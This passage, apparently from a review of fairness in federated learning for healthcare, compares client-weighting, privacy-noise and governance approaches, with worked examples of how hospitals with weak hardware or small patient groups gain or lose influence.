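Models of this size are Transformers, which may work badly when cut into narrow sub-models. *Federated Foundation Models Fine-Tuning with Heterogeneous Compressed Clients* (2026) argues that methods such as FjORD and FedRolex suit convolutional networks, whose parts are fairly independent. Removing part of each layer in a pretrained Transformer can disrupt the relationships it has learned between words or image regions.

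Low-rank fine-tuning keeps the pretrained weights fixed and learns a small addition to them. If $W$ is a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, training produces $W + BA$, where $B$ has 4,096 rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and 4,096 columns. At a rank $r$ of 8, which Roth and colleagues used for their X-ray model, $B$ and $A$ together have 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. At two bytes per number, a client uploads 131 kilobytes for this table instead of 34 megabytes.

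Giving a lower rank to clients with little memory barely reduces the memory they need. Reducing the rank from 8 to 2 makes the addition 98 kilobytes smaller, but the client still has to hold the 34 megabytes of $W$. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the fixed weights take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 4 gigabytes if the client compresses them to half a byte each. Low-rank fine-tuning nearly solves the problem of a slow connection, but it still excludes clients that can't hold the pretrained model in memory.

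Different ranks also bring back the problem of nested sub-models. If Hospital A uses a rank of 8 and Hospital C a rank of 2, only Hospital A trains the last six columns of $B$ and the last six rows of $A$. If the server fills Hospital C's missing entries with zeros before averaging, it shrinks Hospital A's contribution to those columns and rows.

Averaging can distort the result even when the ranks are equal. Suppose $B$ and $A$ are single numbers, and one client returns 1 for both while another returns 3 for both. Each client's addition to the model is the product $BA$, so the additions are 1 and 9, with an average of 5. If the server averages $B$ and $A$ separately, it gets 2 for each, and the addition is only 4. The server can avoid this by averaging the products, but it then has to handle much larger tables.

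Another option is to vary which layers each client fine-tunes. Afzal and colleagues mention Fed-HeLLo, a 2025 method that uses Fisher information to distribute low-rank fine-tuning unequally across clients, layer by layer. The reasoning behind CoCoFL suggests giving weak clients the last layers, so they don't have to backpropagate errors through the whole network. The earlier layers would then learn only from the strong clients.

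### What each method asks of the weakest client

None of the experiments in this section put a demographic group's data mainly on weak machines and then measured how well the finished model worked for that group.

| Method | What the weakest client must do | Did the test link hardware and population? |
|---|---|---|
| FjORD | Train a fifth of the width, about 4% of ResNet-18's parameters | No, the researchers assigned device tiers |
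| FedFIbOS | Train a sixteenth of the parameters and upload a score for each | No, and no results for the weakest clients alone |
| CoCoFL | Hold the whole network, mostly in a compressed format, and train some layers | Partly, with accuracy by device group but not by demographic group |
| FedNCA | Train a complete model of 284 kilobytes | No, random split of patients |
| Gao and colleagues' correction | Train the whole model at its own pace | Partly, with classes linked to speed when showing the problem but not when testing the correction |
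| FairHetero | Train 6% to 13% of the parameters and report its loss | No, emulated hardware groups |
| FedCoRe | Run the full prediction model and a small correction module | No, simulated gaps in the data and no limits on computing power |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | Hold the pretrained model, 4 to 16 gigabytes for 8 billion parameters | No, the FairLoRA tests recorded race but treated all sites as equally fast |

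## Can the server's rules for weighting and selecting clients protect smaller groups?

A server can give extra weight to the clients where the model performs worst. In experiments, this has usually improved their results, sometimes by a lot. But it only helps clients that report to the server, and it can make results worse for everyone else. Most of the rules compare clients rather than groups of people, so they can miss a gap between groups that exists inside every hospital.

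### Giving badly served clients more weight

In the two-client example, client 1's loss is again $w^2/2$ and client 2's is $(w-1)^2/2$, but client 1 now holds 90% of the data and client 2 holds 10%. Weighting the clients by amount of data gives $w = 0.1$, so client 1's loss is 0.005 and client 2's is 0.405.

This weighting assumes that the people who use the model will resemble the training data. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, question that assumption with an example about hardware. Most of the phones that train the model are expensive ones, popular with software engineers, while most of the people the model is for have other phones. Their rule prepares for the worst possible mix of clients:

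$$\min_w \; \max_{\lambda} \; \sum_k \lambda_k F_k(w)$$

Here $F_k$ is client $k$'s loss, and the weights $\lambda_k$ are at least zero and add up to one. For any model, the worst mix puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss, so the rule minimizes the highest loss. During training, the server adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss and shifts weight towards clients with high losses. In the example, the weights settle at one half each, and $w = 0.5$ gives both clients a loss of 0.125.

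*Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* proposes a compromise called q-fair federated learning (q-FFL), which raises each client's loss to a power. With $p_k$ as the client's share of the data, the server minimizes

$$\sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}\, F_k(w)^{\,q+1}$$

The slope of this sum is $\sum_k p_k F_k^{\,q}\, \nabla F_k$, so a client's influence is its data share multiplied by its loss to the power $q$. Setting $q = 0$ gives ordinary weighting, and a very large $q$ gives the worst-case rule. At $q = 1$, the two clients balance where $0.9\,w^3 = 0.1\,(1-w)^3$, which gives $w = 0.325$, so client 2 has 32.5% of the influence although it holds only 10% of the data.

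| Rule | $w$ | Client 1's loss | Client 2's loss | Average over all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight by data | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.405 | 0.045 |
| q-FFL, $q = 1$ | 0.325 | 0.053 | 0.228 | 0.070 |
| q-FFL, $q = 5$ | 0.450 | 0.101 | 0.151 | 0.106 |
| Worst case | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The average loss rises down the table because ordinary weighting already minimizes it. The increase may be much smaller in a large neural network, since one model can sometimes fit both clients' data.

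### What the worst-served clients gained

The q-FFL paper compared ordinary weighting with a tuned value of $q$ on four datasets. The accuracy figures below are averages over five random splits of the data.

| Dataset | $q$ | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 1 | 80.8% → 79.0% | 18.8% → 31.1% |
| Vehicle sensors | 5 | 87.3% → 87.7% | 43.0% → 69.9% |
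| Sentiment of tweets | 1 | 65.1% → 66.5% | 15.9% → 23.0% |
| Shakespeare's plays | 0.001 | 51.1% → 52.1% | 39.7% → 42.1% |

Accuracy for the worst-served clients rose on every dataset, though the gain on Shakespeare is within the variation between runs. Average accuracy fell only on the artificial data. The best $q$ ranged from 0.001 to 5, so developers have to train several models and choose between them. If they choose by average accuracy, they may pick a model that does little for the worst-served clients.

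Giving every client equal weight is simpler than q-FFL, but test results varied more across clients. The paper suggests that equal weighting can overfit clients with very few examples, whereas q-FFL reduces a client's weight once its loss is small.

The worst-case rule can lower accuracy for most people, as it did in Mohri and colleagues' own test. They predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, treating the 413 people with doctorates and the 32,148 without as two separate data sources. The rule raised accuracy for people with doctorates from 69.6% to 71.5% and lowered it for everyone else from 82.2% to 80.2%. Among 10,000 people in the same proportions, that means about two more correct predictions for people with doctorates and about 200 fewer for everyone else.

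This trade might be worthwhile in medicine if the small group had been missing out on treatment. It is harder to justify for people with doctorates, who are not a disadvantaged group. The rule protects the group with the highest loss, regardless of why its loss is high.

The worst-case rule also has a statistical problem when clients are small. If it allows any mix of clients, the main sampling term in Mohri and colleagues' guarantee is inversely proportional to the square root of the smallest client's number of examples. In the three-hospital federation, the term therefore depends on Hospital C's 500 images instead of the total of 10,000, which makes it about 4.5 times as large. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) notes that a phone typically has only a few hundred examples, so it applies the rule to collections of clients. Someone then has to decide how to group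 the clients. Grouping them by language or region could protect a small population, but a collection that mixes it with a larger population would hide it again.

### When equal losses are the wrong goal

Some clients' data are harder to predict than others', whatever the model, so evening out losses may not even out the quality of service. Suppose client 2's labels are so unreliable that its lowest possible loss is 0.3, and its loss is therefore $0.3 + (w-1)^2/2$. The worst-case rule now gives $w = 0.8$, where both losses are 0.32. Compared with $w = 0.5$, client 2's loss is 0.105 lower and client 1's is 0.195 higher. If client 2's lowest possible loss were 0.5 or more, the rule would minimize client 2's loss alone.

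Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026), in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, instead compare each client's loss with the lowest loss that a model could reach on that client's data alone, $F_k^*$. The difference is the client's loss gap:

$$r_k(w) = F_k(w) - F_k^*$$

They consider a model fair if these gaps are similar. In the example, this puts $w$ back at 0.5, where both gaps are 0.125. Their method, EAGLE, adds a penalty for unequal gaps to the average loss. With $K$ clients and a penalty of strength $\lambda$ (here a single number), the server gives client $k$ the weight

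$$1 + \frac{4\lambda}{K-1} \sum_{j \ne k} (r_k - r_j)$$

When handwritten characters were divided very unevenly among ten clients, a penalty of 1 reduced the largest gap from 0.106 under FedAvg to 0.073 and lowered accuracy from 69.2% to 68.7%. The reduction in the gap is uncertain because the gaps varied so much between runs. A penalty of 5 raised the largest gap to 0.203 and lowered accuracy to 65.0%.

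A second dataset, in which some clients had mostly ambiguous digits, shows the danger more clearly. Under FedAvg, every client had a negative gap, meaning the shared model was better for it than its own. A penalty of 3 made the result much fairer as measured by the variance of the gaps, which fell from 0.081 to 0.005. But every client then had a positive gap of at least 0.14, so each would have been better off training alone.

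Loss gap parity could also work against poorly equipped hospitals. If a hospital's old scanner produces blurred images, its lowest possible loss is high, and worse results for its patients count as fair under the rule. Hospitals with few patients face a different problem because Erraji and colleagues estimate $F_k^*$ by training a model on each client's own data, and a model trained on very little data will be poor. The shared model then appears to benefit such a hospital greatly, so the server reduces the hospital's weight. With two clients, a penalty of 0.5 and gaps of 0 and −0.2, the weights are 1.4 and 0.6 respectively.

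In the African tuberculosis study, most local models gave every patient the same diagnosis, so this rule might have reduced the weight of the centres with the least data. Erraji and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs reliable estimates of the lowest loss, and clients that are always available.

### Clients that are often absent

Reweighting can't help a client that never reports, so if client 2 is always absent, $w$ goes to 0 for every value of $q$.

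Occasional absence does less damage. Suppose client 2 misses half the rounds and the server uses the same weights for the clients that report. Ordinary weighting then gives $w = 0.053$ and a loss of 0.449 for client 2. With $q = 1$, the model settles around $w = 0.276$, and client 2's loss is 0.262, compared with 0.228 if it never missed a round. Each absence raises client 2's loss, which gives its next update more weight. q-FFL therefore partly corrects for missed rounds without any record of them.

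*Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (Behfar and Mortier, 2026) argues that fairness should cover the whole of training rather than single rounds. For each client, the method adds up the fall in loss over the rounds the client took part in ($u_k$) and divides by the fraction of time the client was available ($\pi_k$). Training counts as fair if $u_k/\pi_k$ is similar for all clients. By this standard, a client available 20% of the time can fairly receive a quarter of the benefit of one available 80% of the time.

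To even out participation, the server weights its selection of available clients by $1/\pi_k$, where $\pi_k$ is the fraction of time client $k$ is available. Suppose half of a large group of phones are available 80% of the time and the other half 20%. Under uniform random selection, the first half take part four times as often. With weights of 1.25 and 5, both halves take part equally often.

This rule conflicts with the fairness measure. If two phones take part equally often and gain equally each time, their total gains are equal. Dividing those totals by the phones' availabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, makes the second phone's score four times the first's. A formula in Behfar and Mortier's appendix implies the same thing. For an underrepresented population, equal participation seems the better goal, because dividing by availability counts a smaller total gain as fair for a phone with a poor connection.

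Rarely available phones also limit how equal participation can be. If the server selects ten of 100 phones per round, equal participation requires each phone to take part in 10% of rounds, which is impossible for a phone that is available 5% of the time. In the records that Behfar and Mortier used, 213 of 1,000 phones were available less than 5% of the time.

Their experiment used 100 clients, each with two classes of photographs. Their method averaged 80.4% accuracy, compared with 60.1% for q-FFL, and clients participated much more evenly. They also filled in for absent clients with estimates based on each client's last model. This raised Jain's index for benefit, which is 1 when all clients benefit equally, from 0.88 to 0.94, but accuracy did not change. The estimates were added only to the record of each client's benefit, not to the model, so the fairness score improved without any client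 receiving a better model.

### Choosing who takes part

Some servers choose clients by speed to shorten training. *Edge AI in Highly Volatile Environments* (Zaland, Awaysheh and colleagues, 2025) compared this with random selection and with two methods designed to be fairer. In each round, 20 of 50 simulated clients took part. The study measured fairness by applying Jain's index to the number of rounds each client joined. The following results are for handwritten characters and clients with constant speeds. "Similar data" means a random split, and "different data" means that each client had only two of the 62 classes.

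| How the server chose | Jain's index, different data | Hours of training, different data | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.973 | 7.1 | 75.8% | 31.6% |
| Speed divided by past turns | 0.873 | 6.7 | 78.0% | 35.0% |
| Fastest processors | 0.400 | 4.9 | 77.7% | 29.7% |

Choosing the fastest processors meant using the same 20 clients in every round, which is why the index is exactly 20/50. This did no harm when clients had similar data. When their data differed, it gave the lowest accuracy of the three, though only about two percentage points below random selection, even with 30 clients left out.

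The second method is less fair than it sounds. It divides each client's speed score by one plus the number of times the client has already taken part, then selects the clients with the highest results. A client that is four times as fast as another keeps its advantage until it has had about four times as many turns, so long-run participation is proportional to speed. If speeds are spread evenly over the range of connection speeds in the experiment, Jain's index should be about 0.87, which is close to the measured value. Random selection was fairer than either method designed for fairness.

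When clients' speeds changed at random every round, the index was above 0.95 for every method, including those that chose the fastest clients. But these clients had no lasting disadvantage, since one that was slow in one round could be fast in the next, unlike a hospital with an old computer, which is slow in every round.

Selecting clients equally also doesn't guarantee them equal influence, because a selected client can still miss the deadline, take fewer local steps or train only a sub-model.

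### Weighting by gaps between groups

If a model misses more minority patients at every hospital but the hospitals' losses are equal, neither q-FFL nor the worst-case rule gives any hospital extra weight.

Mohri and colleagues' rule can also compare demographic groups instead of clients, if someone records each person's group. The server then minimizes the loss of the worst-served group. They caution that this corrects only bias from training, not bias in the data. If doctors have missed a disease more often in one group, the labels contain those errors, and a model that fits every group's labels equally well will repeat them.

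Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *FairFed*, use group results to set the hospitals' weights. Each hospital first applies a method of its choice to reduce bias in its local training. It also measures the shared model's detection rate for the disadvantaged group minus the rate for the other group, $G_k$. The server compares this with the same difference over all patients, $G$, and adjusts the hospital's weight $\omega_k$:

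$$\Delta_k = |G - G_k|, \qquad \omega_k \leftarrow \omega_k - \beta\,(\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)$$

Here $\bar\Delta$ is the average mismatch and $\beta$ controls the size of the adjustment. The server then rescales the weights so they add up to one. Secure aggregation lets the server calculate $G$ without seeing any single hospital's results.

Suppose the detection rate is 10 percentage points lower for minority patients overall. The gap is 9 points at Hospital A, 12 at Hospital B and 30 at Hospital C, so the mismatches with the overall gap are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.20. With $\beta = 0.2$, Hospital A's weight rises from 0.80 to 0.813 and Hospital B's from 0.15 to 0.161. Hospital C, where the model serves minority patients worst, has its weight halved in one round, from 0.05 to 0.025.

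Ezzeldin and colleagues deliberately give more weight to hospitals whose local correction of bias also suits the whole population. They report fairer models than standard methods produced, especially when clients' data differed greatly. But a hospital can be unusual because it treats a population that the others don't. Reducing its weight could help the average minority patient but harm that hospital's patients.

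The server may also give a small hospital less weight by chance. If the hospital has 20 minority patients with the disease and the model detects 80% of such patients overall, the rate measured at the hospital has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Random error of this size can make the hospital look different from the rest even when it isn't.

FairFed also requires every hospital to record the characteristic that defines the groups, and the published version handles only two groups. A hospital with no sick patients from one of the groups cannot calculate the gap, so it compares its overall accuracy with the federation's instead. The extra evaluation and bias correction add to each hospital's computation in every round, which is a disadvantage for those with slow computers.

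### Privacy noise and small groups

Updates can reveal information about the records behind them, so some federations add random noise. The usual standard is differential privacy. A training method $M$ meets it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of possible results $S$,

$$\Pr(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr(M(D') \in S) + \delta$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, the finished model reveals little about whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

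The standard way to achieve this is to limit each record's gradient to a maximum length $C$, then add noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma C$ to the sum. A group with $g$ records in a batch can move the sum by at most $gC$ in any direction, which is $g/\sigma$ times the noise's standard deviation. In a batch of 32 with one minority patient and $\sigma = 1$, the minority's signal is at most as large as that standard deviation, while the majority's can be 31 times as large. The length limit can widen this gap because it shortens the largest gradients the most, and those tend to come from records that the model fits badly.

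Noise also makes gaps harder to measure. Suppose hospitals add noise with a standard deviation of three patients to every count they report. This changes the detection rate by about half a percentage point for Hospital A's 640 majority patients with the disease, but by 15 points for Hospital C's 20 minority patients, which is enough to hide a serious problem or suggest one that doesn't exist.

Taik and colleagues note that fairness measures sometimes weaken privacy disproportionately for minorities. A plausible reason is that giving a few records more weight makes them easier to detect in the model.

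### Admitting clinics with weaker safeguards

*Inclusive, Differentially Private Federated Learning for Clinical Data* (Parampottupadam, Coşğun and colleagues, 2025) proposes using privacy noise to include clinics that a federation might otherwise turn away. It reports accuracy gains of up to 15% from including under-resourced, less compliant clinics. The revised version, *Inclusive Federated Learning Through Compliance-Weighted Noise Allocation in Healthcare AI*, reports much weaker results.

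The scheme scores each clinic from 0 to 1 on such things as data quality, audit logs and network security. The server then sets the noise for a clinic with score $S$ to

$$\sigma = 0.4 + 0.6\,(1 - S)$$

A clinic with a perfect score gets noise of 0.4, and one with a score of 0.3 gets 0.82. After each round, the server briefly trains each clinic's model on the server's own small dataset with that clinic's amount of noise, then averages the results. Clinics don't have to add the noise themselves, which would require more computing power. They must still comply with privacy law, manage patients' consent and encrypt their data, so the scheme doesn't help clinics that cannot do so.

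Parampottupadam and colleagues tested the scheme on small public sets of breast ultrasound images and chest X-rays, divided among 16 simulated clinics. In the revised breast results, adding 12 less compliant clinics to four compliant ones raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points across five averaging methods, but the gain was not statistically significant. Adjusting the noise to each clinic's score was no better than giving every clinic the same noise (a difference of 0.1 points). With FedAvg and noise, accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 70.9% in a single run without noise.

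The earlier figure probably came from the most favourable case. In the original experiments, one averaging method gained 14.6 points on the breast images, while another lost 12.8.

Even the 2.8 points are weak evidence about underrepresented patients, because the researchers divided the images at random. The less compliant clinics therefore had the same kind of patients as the others and mainly contributed more data. The researchers leave accuracy at individual clinics and for the worst-served group to future work.

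The privacy benefit is also limited. The formal guarantee covers only the server's own dataset of public images, not the clinics' patients. Even for that dataset, $\varepsilon$ was about 1,434 for the breast images and 513 for the X-rays, while the researchers describe values below 10 as conventionally meaningful. The server still receives each clinic's model, and noise protects that model in transit only in the first round.

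By default, about half of a clinic's score comes from the quality of its data and local training. The scheme would therefore admit clinics with poor equipment but add more noise to their contributions, which may make what the model learns from their patients less precise. The added noise would not give those patients a formal privacy guarantee.

### Do these definitions match real harms?

Taik and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on fairness in federated learning and asked whom each definition protected, and from what. They found that researchers often justify their work with examples from healthcare, finance or criminal justice but then test it on standard datasets divided among artificial clients. Fewer than 10% of the papers included tests on data from the field used to justify the work. Only one of the papers on group fairness was both motivated by data from a real federation and tested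 on such data.

The studies in this section mostly fit this description. They tested their rules on tweets, clothing, handwriting and census records, and in one test the "worst-served group" was people with doctorates. Such tests can show that a rule works as designed, but not whether it would improve diagnoses for a hospital's patients.

The review also criticises definitions that confuse protecting the system with protecting the people who depend on it. About a fifth of the papers were on collaborative fairness, which rewards clients according to their contribution. This may suit competing banks, but a hospital that contributes little because its computer is slow would get a worse model.

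Defences against sabotage can have a similar effect. Taik and colleagues cite evidence that they can mistake underrepresented clients for attackers. One common defence replaces the average with the median, the middle value. In the first example, the three hospitals returned 1.20, 0.90 and 0.40 for one parameter. The median is 0.90, and it would still be 0.90 if Hospital C had returned any number lower than its 0.40.

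For a diagnostic model, the most direct harms are missed diseases and unnecessary treatments. Rules based on loss don't measure these harms directly, because a model's loss can fall without changing any diagnosis. A smaller performance gap isn't enough evidence of benefit either, since both FairLoRA and EAGLE sometimes improved a fairness score while making results worse for some patients or clients. Reporting the detection rate for every group, including the worst-served, would show whether any group had gained.

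Only about 8% of the papers in the review dealt with fairness in who takes part. Every measure in this section covers only the clients in the federation, so if 50 hospitals take part equally often, Jain's index is 1 no matter how many others could not join.

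## Would funding, shared infrastructure and governance do more than better algorithms?

Funding can pay for data labelling, network connections and staff, which no training method can supply. But a faster computer doesn't change how much weight the server gives a small hospital's updates, and neither money nor algorithms can settle which disease a model should detect. No published study appears to have compared these remedies directly, so the evidence is mainly arguments and reports from a few programmes.

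### A faster computer or a better formula

In the three-hospital example, Hospital C has 5% of the images but serves 20% of the people who will depend on the model. The table shows how different changes would affect Hospital C's effective weight if every hospital trains for 400 seconds per round, again in the limit of a small learning rate.

| Change | Hospital C's effective weight |
|---|---|
| None | 0.14% |
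| Give Hospital C the same computer as Hospital A | 5.4% |
| Correct for unequal numbers of steps, as FedNova does | 5% |
| Raise Hospital C's weight in the average to 20% | 0.7% |
| Raise its weight and correct for unequal steps | 20% |
| Raise its weight and give it the faster computer | 21.3% |

The computer and the correction have almost the same effect, and the correction needs no new equipment. Raising Hospital C's weight achieves little on its own, but combined with either the computer or the correction, it brings the hospital's influence into line with its population. The hospitals would have to agree on that weight, because it depends on whom they want the model to serve. A high weight also makes the model depend heavily on 500 images and any errors in them.

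These figures assume that Hospital C can take part. If its computer can't hold the model, it needs the new computer. If nobody has labelled its images, none of these changes will help.

### Can wider data overcome biased records?

Rieke, Hancox and colleagues (2020), in *The future of digital health with federated learning*, expected federation itself to make medical AI less biased. Developers often train models on data from only a few sources, so the models can work badly for patients or scanner makes that are rare in those data. Privacy rules and the commercial value of records discourage hospitals from pooling them. Federation lets hospitals train a model together while keeping their own records, so the model can learn from a much wider range of patients, including people with rare diseases. Someone in a remote area could then get the same AI-aided diagnosis as a patient at a hospital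 that sees many such cases. The field trials partly support this, since small hospitals often gained most from the shared model.

Rieke and colleagues, some of whom worked for the processor makers NVIDIA and Intel, described hospitals as having fairly powerful computers and reliable networks, although they expected some to need further investment. Their sample algorithm could put a hospital with a slow computer at a serious disadvantage, because it weights each hospital's update by the number of local training steps used to produce it. If hospitals train for a fixed time, a slow one completes fewer steps, so its update is smaller and also gets a lower weight. In the example above, Hospital C's effective weight would fall from 0.14% to 0.05%.

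Sauer, Pucher and Celi (2024), in *Why federated learning will do little to overcome the deeply embedded biases*, agree that diverse data are a necessary first step but argue that they are not enough, because medical records reflect unequal care. Some devices, such as the pulse oximeter (which measures blood oxygen through the skin), work less well for certain populations. Doctors also test some groups more often than others for reasons unrelated to their illness, and even routine care can differ.

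An invented example shows why more hospitals might not help. Suppose a device detects low oxygen in 95 of 100 affected patients in one group and 85 of 100 in another, and developers use its readings as labels. A model that learned these labels perfectly would miss 5% of cases in the first group and 15% in the second. If every hospital uses the same device, neither adding ten hospitals nor using faster computers would change this gap. The model would also appear equally accurate for both groups in testing if the test labels came from the same device.

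The Florida study of surgical complications is consistent with this argument, since the pooled and federated models had similar gaps between groups. But Sauer and colleagues do not measure how much of the bias in medical models comes from records of this kind. Gaps caused by a group being rare in the data can shrink when more hospitals join, as they did in Poulain and colleagues' simulations.

Sauer and colleagues also doubt that many hospitals could find these errors themselves, because few outside large academic centres have teams with the necessary range of expertise. Their letter recommends that doctors, computer scientists, social scientists, patients and carers study together how the data came about. This is an argument for paying for people's time, whether the data are pooled or federated.

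### When nobody can inspect all the data

Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Federation Opacity and the Promise of Federated Learning in Healthcare*, argue that federation also makes unfairness harder to trace. They use "federation opacity" to mean that nobody can access, analyse or curate the data behind a model. An earlier version, *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025), explains that this adds to the familiar problem that users often can't tell why a neural network gave a particular answer.

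If a model learns a false association from one hospital's poor labels, doctors at other hospitals may give patients the wrong treatment. The developers can't see the labels, so they may be unable to find out which hospital caused the error. That hospital may not know either, and has little reason to check. Without access to the data, developers also can't correct a dataset in which one group is too small or look for more examples of a rare disease.

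Studies of federated learning in healthcare can provide some information about their training data. Soltan and colleagues published the ethnic make-up of the patients at each UK hospital group, and Dayan and colleagues listed the number of cases at each site. Readers can use such counts to see that a group is missing, but not to tell whether a hospital has labelled that group's images badly. Rieke and colleagues acknowledged this limit in 2020 and suggested that federations might set up secure facilities for viewing data inside each hospital.

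### Whose priorities does a federation serve?

The *American Journal of Bioethics* published several replies to Hatherley and colleagues in August 2026. One of them, *Whose Federation? Federation Opacity Through a Global Health Lens* (Viens, Dolatabadi and Kong, 2026), applies the original argument to federations that span richer and poorer countries. Members may be unable to tell whose diseases and priorities the model mainly reflects, so federation can appear to widen participation while hiding large differences in influence.

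The fetal ultrasound trial had this kind of imbalance, with Spain's images influencing the model far more than Malawi's. A doctor in Malawi who knew only that the country's data were included would know very little about how much they influenced the model.

Correcting for unequal steps could reduce this imbalance, but it could not change the model's task. If Malawian hospitals more urgently needed a model for another condition, greater influence over this one would be of limited use to them, and only a say in choosing the task would solve that problem.

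*Whose Federation? Epistemic Closure, Community Exclusion, and the Political Economy of Federated Learning* (Acevedo, AL-Louzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that fairness between institutions is not enough and calls for governance centred on communities. The earlier example of a model that worked equally well at every hospital but missed far more minority patients supports the first point. Giving each hospital an equal vote would not guarantee that anyone raised this problem. Acevedo and colleagues also regard federated learning as incompatible with open science, presumably because outside researchers can't examine the data.

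### Removing the central server

Another reply, *Does Swarm Learning Solve Federation Opacity?* (Bak, Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues, 2026), considers whether a different design would help. In swarm learning, hospitals train on their own data and send model updates directly to one another. They agree on the rules beforehand and record each exchange on a blockchain, a shared log that is very hard to alter. At set intervals, the system elects one hospital's computer as a temporary leader to combine the updates and send the new model to the others. In a 2021 study, models trained with swarm learning to recognise COVID-19, tuberculosis and leukaemia outperformed models trained at single sites.

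Swarm learning avoids giving one organisation control of the server. Its log records who submitted each update and when, which makes errors easier to trace, but it contains no information about the quality of the data behind an update. The log also does not specify who should investigate when a patient comes to harm, or who may exclude a hospital.

Bak and colleagues conclude that hospitals need agreed standards for data, checks and legal responsibility before training begins. Their conclusion is more credible because they have a stake in swarm learning. All of them take part in a swarm learning project except Warnat-Herresthal, who was first author of the 2021 study.

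Swarm learning does little for a hospital with a weak computer. If the temporary leader combines the same updates with the same weights as a central server, it will produce the same model. Hospital C would still be slow, so a fixed interval between averages could exclude it as a server's deadline does. The hospital would presumably also have to run the software for the shared log.

### Sending the data instead

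A hospital that sends its records to a shared database does not need to train a model, so its computing power matters much less. *Global healthcare fairness: We should be sharing more, not less, data* defends large public datasets on grounds of equity. It argues that restricting them because anonymisation is imperfect would slow medical progress too much and would especially harm developing countries, which would become even less represented in the data.

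Sharing can also mean less data to upload over a slow connection. If Hospital C's 500 images are 10 megabytes each, sending them all once takes 5 gigabytes, while uploading the 400-megabyte model in each of 20 rounds takes 8 gigabytes.

*Decoding the genomic symphony* raises the opposite concern of "knowledge colonialism," in which richer institutions take data from poorer ones without returning the resulting knowledge. Federated learning lets hospitals keep their data and decide how to use them. As Rieke and colleagues note, a hospital has no practical way to get its records back once it has released them.

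Pooling data also makes it easier to look for errors, though Sauer and colleagues doubt that any single group could find them all. Bak and colleagues see an advantage in federation here, because the people who hold the data stay involved in checking it. This advantage depends on the hospital having enough staff.

### What counts as a contribution?

Large hospitals may need a reason to join a federation, because the shared model may be little better than one they train alone, as at the largest site in Dayan and colleagues' study. Rieke and colleagues suggested measuring each participant's contribution, such as the computing power it used and the quality of its data, and sharing revenue accordingly. Paying participants by contribution could also discourage free riders, which benefit from the model but contribute little.

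The result depends heavily on how the federation measures a contribution. Many proposals use the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. For hospital $k$ it is

$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $K$ hospitals, and $v(S)$ is the performance of a model trained only by the hospitals in $S$. The formula averages the improvement when hospital $k$ joins, over every order in which the hospitals could join. Calculating this average exactly requires training a model for every combination of hospitals, or more than a million models for 20 hospitals, so in practice researchers estimate it.

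Suppose Hospitals A and B treat majority patients and Hospital C treats minority patients. Data from either A or B are enough to raise the majority's detection rate by 30 percentage points, and only C's data can do the same for the minority. The next table shows how several rules would divide a payment, using the training times from the first example.

| Basis of payment | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
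|---|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Training time | 25.8% | 9.7% | 64.5% |
| Shapley value, minority patients are 5% of the test set | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% |
| Shapley value, both groups count equally | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Hospital C's share of the payment ranges from 5% to nearly two thirds, depending on how it is divided. Paying by training time favours Hospital C only because its computer is slow, so it would earn less after buying a faster one. With the Shapley value, its share depends on the test set. If few test patients belong to the minority, Hospital C's data appear to be worth little, even though no other hospital can supply them.

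Bak and colleagues argue that people have to decide what is valuable before a computer can measure it. They warn against automatically rewarding centres more for contributing more data or computing power, because smaller centres may treat underrepresented populations. They don't insist on identical benefits. Depending on the project, a federation might also value expertise or the diversity of a hospital's patients.

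The kind of reward also matters. Taik and colleagues point out that if a hospital that contributes little gets a worse model, the harm falls on its patients. A hospital with a worse model and less money could then fall further behind. Of the 26 papers on such rewards in their review, only one included experiments on data relevant to the proposed use.

By these standards, the smallest hospital in the Brazilian trial might count as a free rider, because it gained a lot from a model it had contributed very little to. Cutting its access would have saved the other hospitals almost nothing.

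A federation can avoid much of this conflict by giving every hospital the same model and reimbursing each one for the cost of taking part. A large hospital would be paid for labelling thousands of images, and a small one for its staff and connection. The federation would also have to decide who pays to use the finished model. Hatherley and colleagues warn that hospitals may otherwise "pay double", first by contributing data and then by buying access.

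### Equipment, connections and staff

Donated hardware has the clearest result so far. The four Raspberry Pis in the UK trial cost between £180 and £340 in total and were enough for a very small model. Larger models need more computing power. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2024 review in which most papers required graphics processors where the data is held, and most hospitals do not have these.

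Rieke and colleagues mention private cloud services as an alternative to buying equipment. A public funder could pay for them, but the hospital would then have to get permission to move its records to the provider's computers, and do so. A fast cloud processor also can't make up for missing images or labels.

Some hospitals may need a better internet connection before they need a better computer. *Multimodal medical diagnosis*, a review of AI for low-resource settings, describes district hospitals whose upload speeds are measured in kilobits per second. At 100 kilobits per second, uploading the 400-megabyte model once would take almost nine hours. Uploading it for twenty rounds would take more than a week, before counting training time.

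Staff may be the largest expense. From 2022 to 2025, the Nordic-Baltic Federated Health Data Network brought together nine institutions in five countries to train language models on health records, for instance to recognise side effects of drugs. Peltonen and Chomutare (2026) report in *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* that configuring firewalls alone took weeks, and that agreeing on a common model and a code of conduct took months. Every site needed people who could run the software, check the results and find faults.

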